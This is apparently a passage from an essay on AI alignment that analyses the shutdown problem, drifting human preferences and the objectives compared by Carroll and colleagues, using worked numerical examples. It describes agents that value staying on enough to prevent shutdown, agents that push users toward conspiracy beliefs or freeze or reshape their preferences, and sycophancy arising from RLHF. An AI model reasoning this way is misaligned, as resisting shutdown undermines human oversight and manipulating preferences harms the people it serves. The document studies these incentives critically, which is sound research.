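Suppose the agent has a single action, worth 1 or −1 in each round, and the sign has a 10 percent chance of flipping between rounds. The discount factor is 0.95, so a unit in the next round counts for 0.95 now. The human tells the agent the current sign in every round, and the agent acts only when the sign is positive. Let V₊ be the expected discounted value of staying on when the sign is positive, and V₋ the value when it is negative. Then

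V₊ = 1 + 0.95(0.9V₊ + 0.1V₋)

V₋ = 0.95(0.1V₊ + 0.9V₋)

The solution is V₊ = 12.1 and V₋ = 7.9. If the agent obeys a pause while the action is harmful, it can still expect 7.9 units from later rounds in which the action is welcome again, whereas permanent shutdown is worth 0. If it ignored the pause and acted, it would lose one unit immediately and gain nothing.

| Chance of a flip per round | Value of idling while the action is harmful | Value of staying on while the action is good |
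|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 17.2 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

With no drift, an agent whose only action is harmful is indifferent between idling and permanent shutdown. The faster the drift, the more the agent gains by staying on. Drift therefore gives it more reason to obey a pause but less reason to accept permanent shutdown. The gain is smaller when the agent cares less about the future. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.95, idling at a 10 percent flip rate is worth only 0.17.

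The 7.9 units from staying on depend entirely on what the agent learns later. If it could never find out whether the action is currently good or bad, the action would always be more likely bad than good after a rejection, though by a shrinking margin. The agent would then never act, and staying on would be worth nothing. It therefore has a strong reason to keep consulting the human, as the hopeful view of drift predicts, but it also has a reason to avoid permanent removal.

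According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a theorem by Thornley covers agents that have consistent preferences and care about tampering with a shutdown button only because of what the tampering leads to. Such an agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what follows from a press. The idling agent values staying on at 7.9 and permanent shutdown at 0, so it would prevent the shutdown if it had the means.

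A good reply to this argument is that if Ines foresees her preferences changing, she has already taken those 7.9 units into account. If she orders a final shutdown when she could have ordered a pause, she must think the assistant's presence does some harm that its calculation leaves out. For example, it may intrude on her privacy in a way it hasn't recognized. If the intrusion takes away more than 0.4 units per round, it outweighs everything the assistant would do for her later. A rational assistant should infer something like this from her order and shut down.

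The reply fails if Ines assumes that she will always feel as she does now. She would then see no future use for the assistant and remove it, even though she would later be glad to have it. An assistant that suspects this has to weigh whether she overlooked future changes in her preferences or took them into account. Suppose that keeping it would do 7.9 units of good in the first case and 7.9 units of harm in the second. It should obey only if it thinks the second case is more likely. If the harm were ten times greater, it should obey if it puts the probability of the second case above about 9 percent. The calculation does not settle whether an order should express a person's present or future wishes.

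Much of the conflict disappears if Ines can easily reverse the shutdown. Suppose restarting the assistant reduces the total value by 1 unit, and she does it as soon as she wants its help. Shutting down while the action is harmful is then worth 7.3 units instead of 0, so the assistant gains less than 0.7 units by staying on. It has to rely on her to notice when her preferences have changed, because it can't ask her while it is off.

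### An experiment with a moving goal

A related hope is that drift will make agents careful about actions they can't undo. An agent that accounts for possible changes in what its user wants has a reason to keep options open. *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (Mayer, 2024), an MIT master's thesis supervised by Hadfield-Menell, gives this possibility as one reason to study assistance games with changing preferences.

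Mayer studied a robot assisting a human in grid worlds with two or four locations. The goal moved from time to time, and the robot could take irreversible actions that removed possible moves from the world. Mayer varied how often the goal moved and how well the human played, and measured how often the robot took irreversible actions.

In these games, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often if the human acted at random or only approximately optimally. It rarely took any when the human acted optimally.

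One possible explanation is that keeping an option open helps only if the robot can tell when to use it. When the goal moves often and the human's behavior reveals little about where it is, the robot can't make good use of the options it preserves, so it loses less by closing them. This would explain why caution becomes less valuable, but not what the robot gains from an irreversible action.

The experiment measured irreversible actions rather than obedience to a shutdown order, and its worlds, with two or four locations, were far simpler than Ines's flat. Still, the results are consistent with the other arguments against relying on drift. Changing preferences keep an agent uncertain, but whether it acts cautiously depends on how much it can learn from the person it serves.

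## Which of a person's changing preferences the agent serves

An assistant that learns a person's preferences also needs to know which of them count. If those preferences, θ, are fixed, there is only one set to serve. If θ changes, "satisfy Ines's preferences" could refer to what she wanted when she installed the assistant, what she wants tonight, or what she will want in ten years. The choice affects what the assistant should do and how much weight it should give her instruction to stop.

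Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with another Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Refusing would override what Alice wants now, but placing the order would break an instruction she gave for exactly this situation.

The problem gets harder if the assistant can affect what Alice wants. Suppose its designers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It would then ignore her original request and support her unhealthy habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied and would approve of what the assistant did, even though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

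Learning more about Alice doesn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant already knows every set of preferences she could have and how each action would change them, but it still needs a rule for choosing which set to serve.

### A decision process with changing rewards

Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- a set of world states s
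- a set Θ of values that the preference parameter θ can take
- a set of actions a for the AI system
- a transition rule P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of each next state and each next θ
- a reward function R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) for every θ in Θ

An ordinary Markov decision process has only one reward function. In a DR-MDP, each θ gives a reward function that can score any step, including steps taken while the person had a different θ. Ines, who now likes 22 degrees, can judge how the assistant heated the flat when she liked 20, and she can say how it should treat her if her tastes change again.

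A policy, the agent's complete plan of action, is optimal with respect to one θ if it has the highest expected total reward when every step is scored using that θ. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. Changing preferences don't always create this ambiguity. If Ines would want the assistant to call a plumber about a burst pipe whatever preferences she could have, it can make the call without deciding which of those preferences to serve.

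Treating θ as part of the hidden state, as a POMDP does, doesn't settle which of the person's preferences the agent should serve. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward can represent a scoring rule once someone has chosen it, if the state includes the whole history, but their proof doesn't establish which rule to choose.

Their main example concerns Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, which counts as a push, he has a conspiracy theorist's preferences at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural preferences.

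| Bob's preferences | Score for doing nothing | Score for a push |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to push him, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants it always to push him, even if he has stopped being one. No policy is best by both standards, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

### Serving the initial preferences

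An agent that serves the person's initial preferences maximizes the expected value of

Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

where the sum covers all T steps of the interaction. The preferences the person had at the start score everything that happens later. According to Carroll and colleagues, developers come close to this objective when they learn a reward function from someone's feedback and then train a system to maximize it over long interactions.

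Under this objective, an order to stop matters only as evidence about θ₀. If Ines sends back a kind of curry she requested in her first week, the assistant has to work out whether she never liked it or has since stopped liking it. If she has stopped liking it, the assistant should keep serving it.

This seems to protect people from manipulation, because an agent gains nothing by changing someone's preferences if the new ones are never used to score its actions. The agent never pushes Bob if he starts with his natural preferences, but it pushes him at every step if he starts as a conspiracy theorist. If he later recovers his natural preferences, it pushes him back, even though he now objects. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time might not end it, because while he is still a conspiracy theorist, he may say he wants to stay one.

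They describe how such an agent might restrict what a person does in a variant of the cooking game *Overcooked*. The human player first cares about delivering finished dishes, then comes to enjoy whichever task they perform. A robot serving the initial preferences has a reason to stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, because the player might enjoy it and switch to a way of playing that scores worse by those initial preferences.

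Serving the initial preferences can even give an agent a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he does, he will hate it. Judged by his original ambition, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, even though each step then scores −10 by his new preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapted the case from the philosopher Parfit (1984), who writes in *Reasons and Persons* that from the age of 7 to 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, though he thought no less of poetry. If his past desires still counted equally, he would have a strong reason to write poems now, which he says most people would find hard to believe.

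### Serving the preferences of each moment

An agent can instead let the person judge each step by the preferences they have at that step:

Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective. A recommender system trained with reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to maximize total clicks comes close to it, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

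If Bob starts with his natural preferences, the agent earns 10 per step by never pushing him. If it pushes him at every step, it loses 100 on the first push and earns 100 on each later one, for a total of 100(T − 1) − 100 over T steps.

| Steps T | Never push | Always push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The agent therefore always pushes if there are more than two steps, even though its calculation includes the exact strength of Bob's objection. If there are ten steps, the first push leaves the agent 110 worse off than doing nothing, but it then gains an extra 90 on each of the nine remaining steps.

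An order to stop therefore has full weight for the current step and none for later ones, except as evidence of what the person will want then. If the agent can't influence θ, this fits the hopeful view of drift fairly well, because the agent keeps asking what the person wants now in order to judge its current action. The idling agent that obeyed every pause but valued staying on at 7.9 units also served current preferences. If it had served the initial preferences instead, and its action had been good at the start, it would have valued acting in every round at 20 units and treated all later refusals as irrelevant.

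If the agent can influence θ, a refusal may last only until the agent changes the person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases with two sets of preferences, no randomness, and an irreversible change from one set to the other. They prove that if the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, every optimal policy brings the change about over a long enough horizon.

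The agent may even do something that none of the person's possible selves wants. In another of their examples, doing nothing scores 5 per step by the person's original preferences and 25 by the changed ones, while influencing the person scores 0 and 20, respectively. Both sets of preferences favor doing nothing by 5 points. But influencing the person keeps them in the changed state, where both actions score higher. Over ten steps, an agent that influences the person nine times and then does nothing collects 185 points, compared with 50 for leaving them alone.

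A defender of this objective could answer that if the scores are right, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist really is better for him. This answer assumes that scores from different times are on the same scale and that their sum measures how well his life goes. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The defender might also say that if natural Bob dreads the change, he should score the first push far below −100, and lower still when more steps will follow. But influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, natural Bob would then have to lower his again, and the two would keep changing their scores indefinitely.

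### Serving the final preferences

People often understand their lives better in hindsight, which is a reason to let the preferences they end up with judge everything that came before:

Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_T)

This objective gives the agent the most freedom to influence people. With Bob, the agent pushes even if there is only one step. The push makes him a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at 100, while doing nothing leaves him with his natural preferences and a score of 10. The sum leaves out the −100 that Bob would give the push under his natural preferences.

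An agent that serves the person's final preferences treats an order to stop only as a forecast of what the person will think at the end. If the agent can change the person's mind by then, it can make the forecast wrong, so it has more reason to win approval later, as the assistant did with Alice, than to get permission now.

Carroll and colleagues see a similarity with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots in which people compare finished answers. People judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. The comparison is loose because it counts the effect of reading one answer as a change of preference, but it fits chatbots' known tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

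### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column of the table shows what an agent with each objective would do with Bob if he starts with his natural preferences and there are more than two steps.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | What the agent does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Always pushes | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores |
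| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Always pushes | Ignores objections the person no longer holds |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Never pushes | Can lock people in, or make their later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person might have had at that step without the agent, weighted by probability | Never pushes | Can't aim for better preferences than the person would have developed alone, and can still reward harmful influence |
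| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Never pushes | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has at that step, with no regard for later steps | Never pushes | Limits what the agent can do, and can still reward quick forms of influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set chosen | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it can still change the person |
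| ParetoUD | Every set the person could reach | Never pushes | Inaction may be the only policy allowed |

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. It concludes that each one either tends to cause undesirable AI influence on people or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution.

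Several objectives that leave Bob alone fail in other cases. Natural shifts reward and myopic reward would both turn Derek into an unhappy poet. A myopic recommender would also serve clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon can correct that mistake, but it also lets the system gain from slower kinds of influence. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A video site that always recommends the video with the longest predicted viewing session, and keeps retraining the predictor on the results, can end up planning for the whole session.

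The effect of the constrained objective depends on whether the agent can influence people's preferences. If drift is exogenous, the constraint has no effect and the objective is the same as real-time reward. If the agent can influence the drift, the constraint may rule out nearly every action, because almost any help could change what someone wants.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which first requires a policy to be "unambiguously desirable", meaning at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could reach. The agent then chooses one of these policies that it can't improve under one set of preferences without making it worse under another. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with today's Taylor that staying undecided is worst.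 The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

Under this rule, the person's current self and any self they might become can each veto a plan they rate below inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Each of the other seven objectives can recommend a policy that at least one of the person's selves would rate worse than not having the system at all.

Carroll and colleagues argue that no ninth rule would get every case right, using the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Her rewards and transitions are identical to Bob's. A general rule based only on rewards and transitions must therefore treat the two cases alike, so anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana and the other system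 should leave Bob alone needs a reason that isn't in the model.

### Drift and uncertainty about the initial preferences

The agent's objective also determines whether uncertainty from drift gives it a reason to defer. An agent that serves the person's initial preferences can remain uncertain about them forever and still have almost no reason to listen to what the person says now. The following calculation is illustrative and not a published result.

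As before, the value of an action to Ines, U, follows a random walk with weekly step variance q = 0.01, and the assistant takes one reading a week with error variance r = 1. It begins with a flat prior and takes its first reading on the day she installs it. Its target is U₀, the action's value to her on that day.

U₀ never changes, but later readings give less and less information about it, because they measure a preference that has moved. A random walk has the same statistics when run backwards, so estimating where it started from later readings is the same problem as estimating where it is now from earlier ones. The steady-state formula therefore applies, and the variance of the estimate never falls below about 0.095.

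Premise 1 of the argument from drift therefore holds, because the agent never becomes sure of its target. But premise 3, that the human can resolve the uncertainty, fails if today's Ines can't report her original preference any better than the assistant can estimate it. Even if she told the assistant, a year after installing it, exactly what the action is worth to her now, the assistant's variance about U₀ would fall by only about 0.01 percent.

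Suppose that after this year the assistant estimates the action was worth 0.1 to her at the start and is worth 0 now. The table shows how the assistant would value its options if it went by her original preferences.

| Option | Expected value by the initial preferences |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.10 |
| Let Ines decide by what she wants now | 0.05 |
| Let Ines decide by what she wanted at the start, if she remembers perfectly | 0.18 |

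The assistant acts without asking Ines unless she remembers her earlier preferences, U₀, well and is willing to answer according to them. Otherwise, her saying no today gives the assistant almost no information about U₀.

An agent that serves her present preferences is just as uncertain, but she can resolve that uncertainty. Letting her decide is therefore worth 0.123 units, the value found earlier for an estimate of 0.

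An agent serving the preferences Ines will have a year from now is more uncertain still, with a variance of 0.615, but letting her decide today is again worth 0.123. In a random walk the expected change is zero, so what she wants now is the best forecast of what she will want later. This result depends on the type of drift and on the agent having no influence over what she comes to want. If her preference instead returns to a known average, with ρ at 0.9 a week, only 0.4 percent of today's departure from the average will be left after a year, so the agent learns almost nothing about the final value from her answer.

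### Earlier commitments and present autonomy

Parfit gives an example that supports honoring a person's earlier preferences over his later ones. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her, and to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to consent. Parfit finds it plausible for her to think that he can't release her from the promise, because she made it to the young man she married.

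The wife is in much the same position as Alice's assistant. But Parfit also reports the more common view that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise made to them. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, and then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. The usual exceptions are cases where something clouds the person's judgment, such as addiction, severe pain or extraordinary temptation. On this view, the assistant should order Alice's fast food if she has reconsidered how she wants to live, but it may have grounds to refuse if she is overcome by a craving she asked it to resist.

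There are also reasons to doubt that later preferences should always have authority over present ones. Parfit discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who loves risk and spontaneity but expects to value wealth and security in twenty years. Parfit argues that if the man thinks those future values are worthless, he can't rationally give them the same weight as his present ones. Counting all desires equally, whenever they occur, has odd results too. Someone who worked for fifty years to save Venice and then lost all interest in it might have to keep donating for the rest of his life.

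Carroll and colleagues connect their initial-reward objective with what Parfit calls the present-aim theory, on which a person's present aims should guide what they do. The objective fits the theory more closely if the agent makes a new plan at every step and scores the whole plan by the person's current preferences. Such an agent would encourage Derek while he longed to be a poet and stop once he hated it. If the person ordered the agent to stop, it would apply that preference to the entire plan, not just the current step.

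According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalized assistants commonly work in a similar way, targeting the preferences they currently infer from the user. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments, and that satisfying those preferences doesn't show whether a system respected the person's agency or shaped what they came to want. Bob's case supports this, because an agent that replans around his current preferences would keep pushing him if he was a conspiracy theorist when it began assisting him.

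Parfit separates two questions that these objectives treat as one. He thinks that in judging what would be best for someone, we should give equal weight to all parts of their life and no extra weight to their present desires. But he thinks it may still be wrong to force them to do what is best, because that would infringe their autonomy. An assistant that accepted this would obey Ines's order to stop because the decision is hers, even if it was sure she would regret it. Its obedience would not depend on being uncertain about her preferences or on whether they drift.

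Respecting a person's autonomy gives the agent less guidance if the agent has shaped the person's choice. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) notes how hard it is in practice to tell legitimate changes of preference from undue influence. One test, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, accepts a nudge if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. Pushing Bob would pass this test, since he would approve afterwards. Richard Pettigrew's stricter test requires the person to approve both before and after, so it rules out nudging Diana as well as pushing Bob.

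*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of changing moral judgments, similarly argues that designers need to understand why people's preferences changed to decide whether an AI system should follow the latest ones, earlier ones or some combination. They might want to follow a later judgment if it reflects a better-formed view, and to ignore it if the person had stopped considering all the information.

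An assistant could ask Alice which of her requests should count, but she would answer from her current preferences, and she has already given the opposite answer in the past. In practice, the off switch may settle which request the assistant follows. Carroll and colleagues observe that an AI assistant, unlike a person trying to keep a resolution, can credibly commit to a plan, provided its user can't switch it off. As long as Alice controls the switch, she can release the assistant from her earlier instruction, so it could hold her to that instruction against her will only by resisting shutdown.

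## When the agent gains by stabilizing the person

The fourth premise of the argument from drift is that the agent can't easily slow or stop the changes in Ines's preferences. If it can, it may gain by doing so, because the uncertainty that gives it a reason to ask her also causes its mistakes.

### What a moving target costs

Suppose the assistant takes its weekly reading of Ines's preference θ and then chooses an action a, with the reward −(a − θ)². It does best by choosing its average estimate of θ, and its expected loss is then exactly the variance of its belief. With the drift and reading error used earlier (q = 0.01, r = 1), that variance settles at 0.095. If the discount factor is 0.99 a week, the total expected loss from tracking her is

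0.0951 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 9.5

If the drift stopped today, each new reading would bring the assistant closer to a fixed target. After n more readings the variance would be 1/(10.5 + n), where 10.5 is 1 divided by the present variance. The remaining loss would be

Σ 0.99ⁿ / (10.5 + n) ≈ 2.0

The assistant would therefore accept a one-time loss of up to about 7.5 units to stop the drift. This calculation is illustrative and unpublished, but it uses only the standard formulas for tracking a random walk.

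The gain from stopping the drift depends heavily on how accurately the assistant reads her preferences. If the error variance of its readings were 0.01 instead of 1, it would lose only 0.62 units in total by tracking her, and stopping the drift would save 0.58. An assistant that understands people well therefore has less reason to stop their preferences from drifting, though it may also be better at doing so.

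The assistant could instead ask Ines about her preferences. Suppose she always answers accurately, and each question takes c units of her time and attention. Asking every week eliminates the assistant's errors and loses 100c in total. This is better than tracking her without questions if c is below 0.095. If c is below 0.02, it is also better than stopping the drift and then only watching her, even if stopping the drift loses nothing.

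But an assistant that has stopped the drift can also ask, and it needs to ask only once. Asking every week therefore leads to a smaller total loss only if stopping the drift causes a greater loss than asking 99 questions. The table shows the total loss for several values of c, excluding the loss from stopping the drift.

| Loss per question | Ask every week | Ask at the best regular interval | Stop the drift, then ask once |
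|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 2.7 (every three weeks) | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 5.7 (every seven weeks) | 0.2 |

The assistant has less incentive to stabilize Ines's preference when it loses only 0.01 units per question, but some incentive remains. It would give up at most about 1 unit to stop the drift, compared with 7.5 if it couldn't ask at all. If it stops the drift and asks once, it knows her preference permanently and has no further reason to consult her about it.

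### Freezing, moving and making predictable

"Stabilizing" covers several things an assistant might do to a person, and they don't have the same effect on her.

Freezing stops Ines's current preference from changing, for example by never offering her anything unfamiliar. She ends up with a preference she really had, but she keeps it longer than she otherwise would have. The 7.5 units are the value of freezing.

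Moving shifts Ines's preference to one that is easier to satisfy. With the squared-gap reward, the assistant gains nothing from this if it can provide every temperature equally well. But suppose she prefers 22 degrees and the boiler can't heat the flat above 21. She loses 1 unit a week, or 100 in total, however well the assistant knows her preference. Getting her used to 21 degrees would gain up to 100 units, far more than freezing would. So an agent can gain from moving a person's preference even when it has no uncertainty left about it.

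The assistant can make Ines more predictable without stopping her from changing, because the loss comes only from changes it can't foresee. If she followed a seasonal plan that took her from stews to salads and back, her tastes would change all year and the assistant would still know them. The assistant could also encourage her to express her wishes more consistently. If she set the dial at the same time each evening, and this cut the error variance of its readings to a quarter, the total loss from tracking her would roughly halve. Ines might welcome that, since in an assistance game she has her own reason to make her wishes clear. Some of what makes a person predictable is therefore ordinary cooperation.

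### When the incentive exists

A definition from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 work on changing reward functions covers all of these acts. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with a system that does nothing. Under this definition, freezing Ines's preferences counts as influence because they would have changed if the assistant had left her alone.

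*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to look for such incentives before anyone runs the system. Researchers draw a causal influence diagram, which links the system's decisions, the features of the world they affect and the reward. If a path runs from a decision through the user's state of mind to the reward, the system has an incentive to control that state. For Ines's assistant, one such path runs from this week's menu through next month's tastes to next month's reward.

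Four conditions have to hold for the incentive to be worth acting on:

- **The agent can influence the drift.** If the drift is exogenous, the agent has nothing to gain by trying to stop it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that the price of influence matters too, and that a system that can change people cheaply will often have an incentive to do so.
- **The altered preferences count.** They usually count because the agent's objective scores later actions by them.
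- **The horizon is long enough.** With a weekly discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99, freezing saves only 0.35 units. An agent that cares only about the current week gains nothing from it.
- **No penalty outweighs the gain.** In the example, a penalty of more than 7.5 units for interfering with her natural changes would be enough.

The condition about altered preferences has an exception. An agent that serves only the preferences Ines had on the first day can also gain by stabilizing her if it is still learning what they were, because her later behavior is evidence about them and drift makes that evidence less reliable. Suppose the agent starts with a flat prior and takes its first reading on the first day. Its total loss, measured by her original preferences, is about 11.7 if she drifts and 4.7 if she doesn't. Freezing her preferences on the first day would reduce its loss by about 7 units,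 almost as much as it would for an agent that serves her current preferences.

A system may also have an incentive to influence people and not act on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list limited data, too little training, low capacity and training that settles on a merely adequate strategy among the possible reasons. These limits offer little reassurance because developers work to remove all of them. Influence can also occur without any incentive, for instance when a language model imitates manipulative text in its training data.

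### Russell's warning and the case for stable preferences

Russell treats changing preferences as one of the unsolved problems of the uncertainty approach. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes that a machine might subtly alter a person's surroundings and so gradually mold their preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. He compares this to the way culture and propaganda lead people to accept existing power structures. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes a related danger in social media, where an algorithm that maximizes clicks over the long term will learn to manipulate people so that their clicking becomes more predictable.

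These warnings are about changing people and making them predictable. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, quote Russell's description of the user's mind as part of the environment that an algorithm learns to modify. They compare this to the observer effect, since a system that learns preferences often changes them too.

If the danger is that machines change what people want, a natural remedy is to reward machines for leaving preferences as they are. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, work this out for a recommender system. They represent a person's preferences as an arrow p of length 1, and each item the system can recommend as another such arrow, v. The person's liking for an item is the inner product p·v, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right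 angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each recommendation, the preference becomes

p + η(p·v)v

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how impressionable the person is. People move towards what they like and away from what they dislike.

A system can maximize liking in this model by picking any item the person likes at all and recommending it forever. Suppose η is 0.1 and the person starts out only half keen on an item, with p·v = 0.5. After ten recommendations their liking has risen to 0.83, and after twenty to 0.97. The system only needs to know whether the person initially likes or dislikes the item. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that such dynamics reward systems that learn very little about people and change them instead.

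An agent that can influence how a person's preferences change may be able to stop learning after a single yes-or-no answer. This is a serious problem for the hopeful view of drift, which assumes that an agent facing changeable preferences will keep learning.

Dean and Morgenstern therefore propose a second objective, p·p₀, which rewards the system for keeping the person's preferences close to their original ones, p₀. Always recommending the closest available item fails, because even a close item gradually pulls the person towards it. Choosing at random among several items, with suitable probabilities, works much better. If someone's taste lies halfway between two kinds of music, an equal mixture of the two pulls them equally in both directions. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the choice of items is rich enough and people become less impressionable over time, the total shortfall from perfect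 stability grows only logarithmically with the number of recommendations.

Whether this objective protects people or keeps them from changing on their own depends on why their preferences change. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, only recommendations change preferences, so keeping preferences stable is the same as not manipulating anyone. They leave to future work the case where preferences also change for internal reasons, and where the same objective would reward a system for counteracting changes it didn't cause. If Ines began to tire of pop and prefer opera, the system would score better by steering her back to pop.

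For this reason, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) warns against a system that actively tries to keep preferences static. It also compares people's preferences with the ones they would have developed under random recommendations, its stand-in for having no recommender. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a limit on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. The baseline matters there too, because if the limit applies to any change from last week's preferences, a system can freeze them without counting toward the limit at all.

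### Would a good agent protect the freedom to change?

Most people would object to an assistant that kept them as they are. If Ines values being free to change, an agent that serves her should count that among her preferences. In the example, freezing her preferences saves 7.5 units over a horizon equivalent to 100 weeks. If she values her freedom at more than 0.075 units a week, the assistant should let her preferences change. If it can ask her accurate questions for 0.01 units each, the threshold falls to about 0.01 units a week.

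The uncertainty argument strengthens this reply, because freezing someone is also an action they might not want. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Ines values her freedom at 0.2 units a week, or 20 in total, and an 80 percent chance that she doesn't mind being frozen. Freezing her without asking is worth 7.5 − 0.2 × 20 = 3.5. Asking first and freezing her only if she doesn't mind is worth 0.8 × 7.5 = 6. An uncertain agent would therefore ask before stabilizing her, as it would before booking a hotel.

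That works for a single, visible decision. But hundreds of small decisions can also keep a person's preferences from changing, and Ines can't veto a recipe she never learns about. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that people are often unaware of how AI systems influence them, and even the designers may not fully understand what a system is doing.

Asking about a preference can also change it. The forum post *on preference manipulation in reward learning processes* gives the example of an AI system that asks clarifying questions while making dinner with a person. If the system remarks that one dish is healthier or more popular, that may change what the person wants. Ines's assistant could likewise ask whether she would like to "stop wasting money on meals she might not enjoy".

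A more basic difficulty is that the wish to stay free can also change. Suppose Ines values her freedom at 20 units in total, so freezing her preferences would leave her 12.5 units worse off. If the assistant can first persuade her to stop caring about her freedom, and 5 units are lost during the persuasion, it can then freeze her preferences for a net gain of 2.5 units. An agent that scores each step by the preferences she has at that step will do this. She could also wish to keep valuing her freedom, but the assistant could weaken that wish too.

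An agent that scored everything by her original preferences would gain nothing by stabilizing her, but it would also ignore a wish for freedom she developed later.

Russell notes that preference change is hard to explain as a rational process, because a person whose preferences change becomes less likely to satisfy the ones they have now. Someone who considered only their present aims might therefore ask for their preferences to stay the same. Russell also considers the ability to change preferences essential, since newborn babies lack the rich preferences of adults and have to acquire them. An agent can't infer from a list of what someone currently likes that they value being able to change. It has to learn that as a separate preference, if the person has it.

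Learning it from behavior is difficult. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward into behavior, with all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behavior if the observer assumes a suitable planner. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are at least as simple as the sensible one. An explanation that gives the person exactly the opposite preferences is also about as simple.

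Suppose Ines orders a different dish every Friday. She may enjoy variety, her tastes may be drifting, or she may have a fixed favorite that she keeps failing to find. In the last case, an assistant that settles on one dish is helping her. The assistant can't tell which explanation is right by observing more Fridays unless it also assumes something about how her choices relate to what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the task is hopeless. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share assumptions an AI system could also use. A designer could have the agent assume that people who keep changing usually want to be able to change. The protection would then come from the designer's judgment, and the agent's uncertainty about Ines would add little.

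### Experiments on steering

The first experiments on these incentives used simulated people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues built a recommender for users whose preferences were represented as directions on a circle. The users began near 130 degrees and gradually adopted preferences they expected the system to satisfy. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so the recommender could get more engagement from them. The researchers compared a short-sighted system with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over ten steps. They also trained a long-term system with an added reward for content that suited users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

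| Preferences used to score the content | Short-sighted system | Long-term system | Long-term system with added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they had at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

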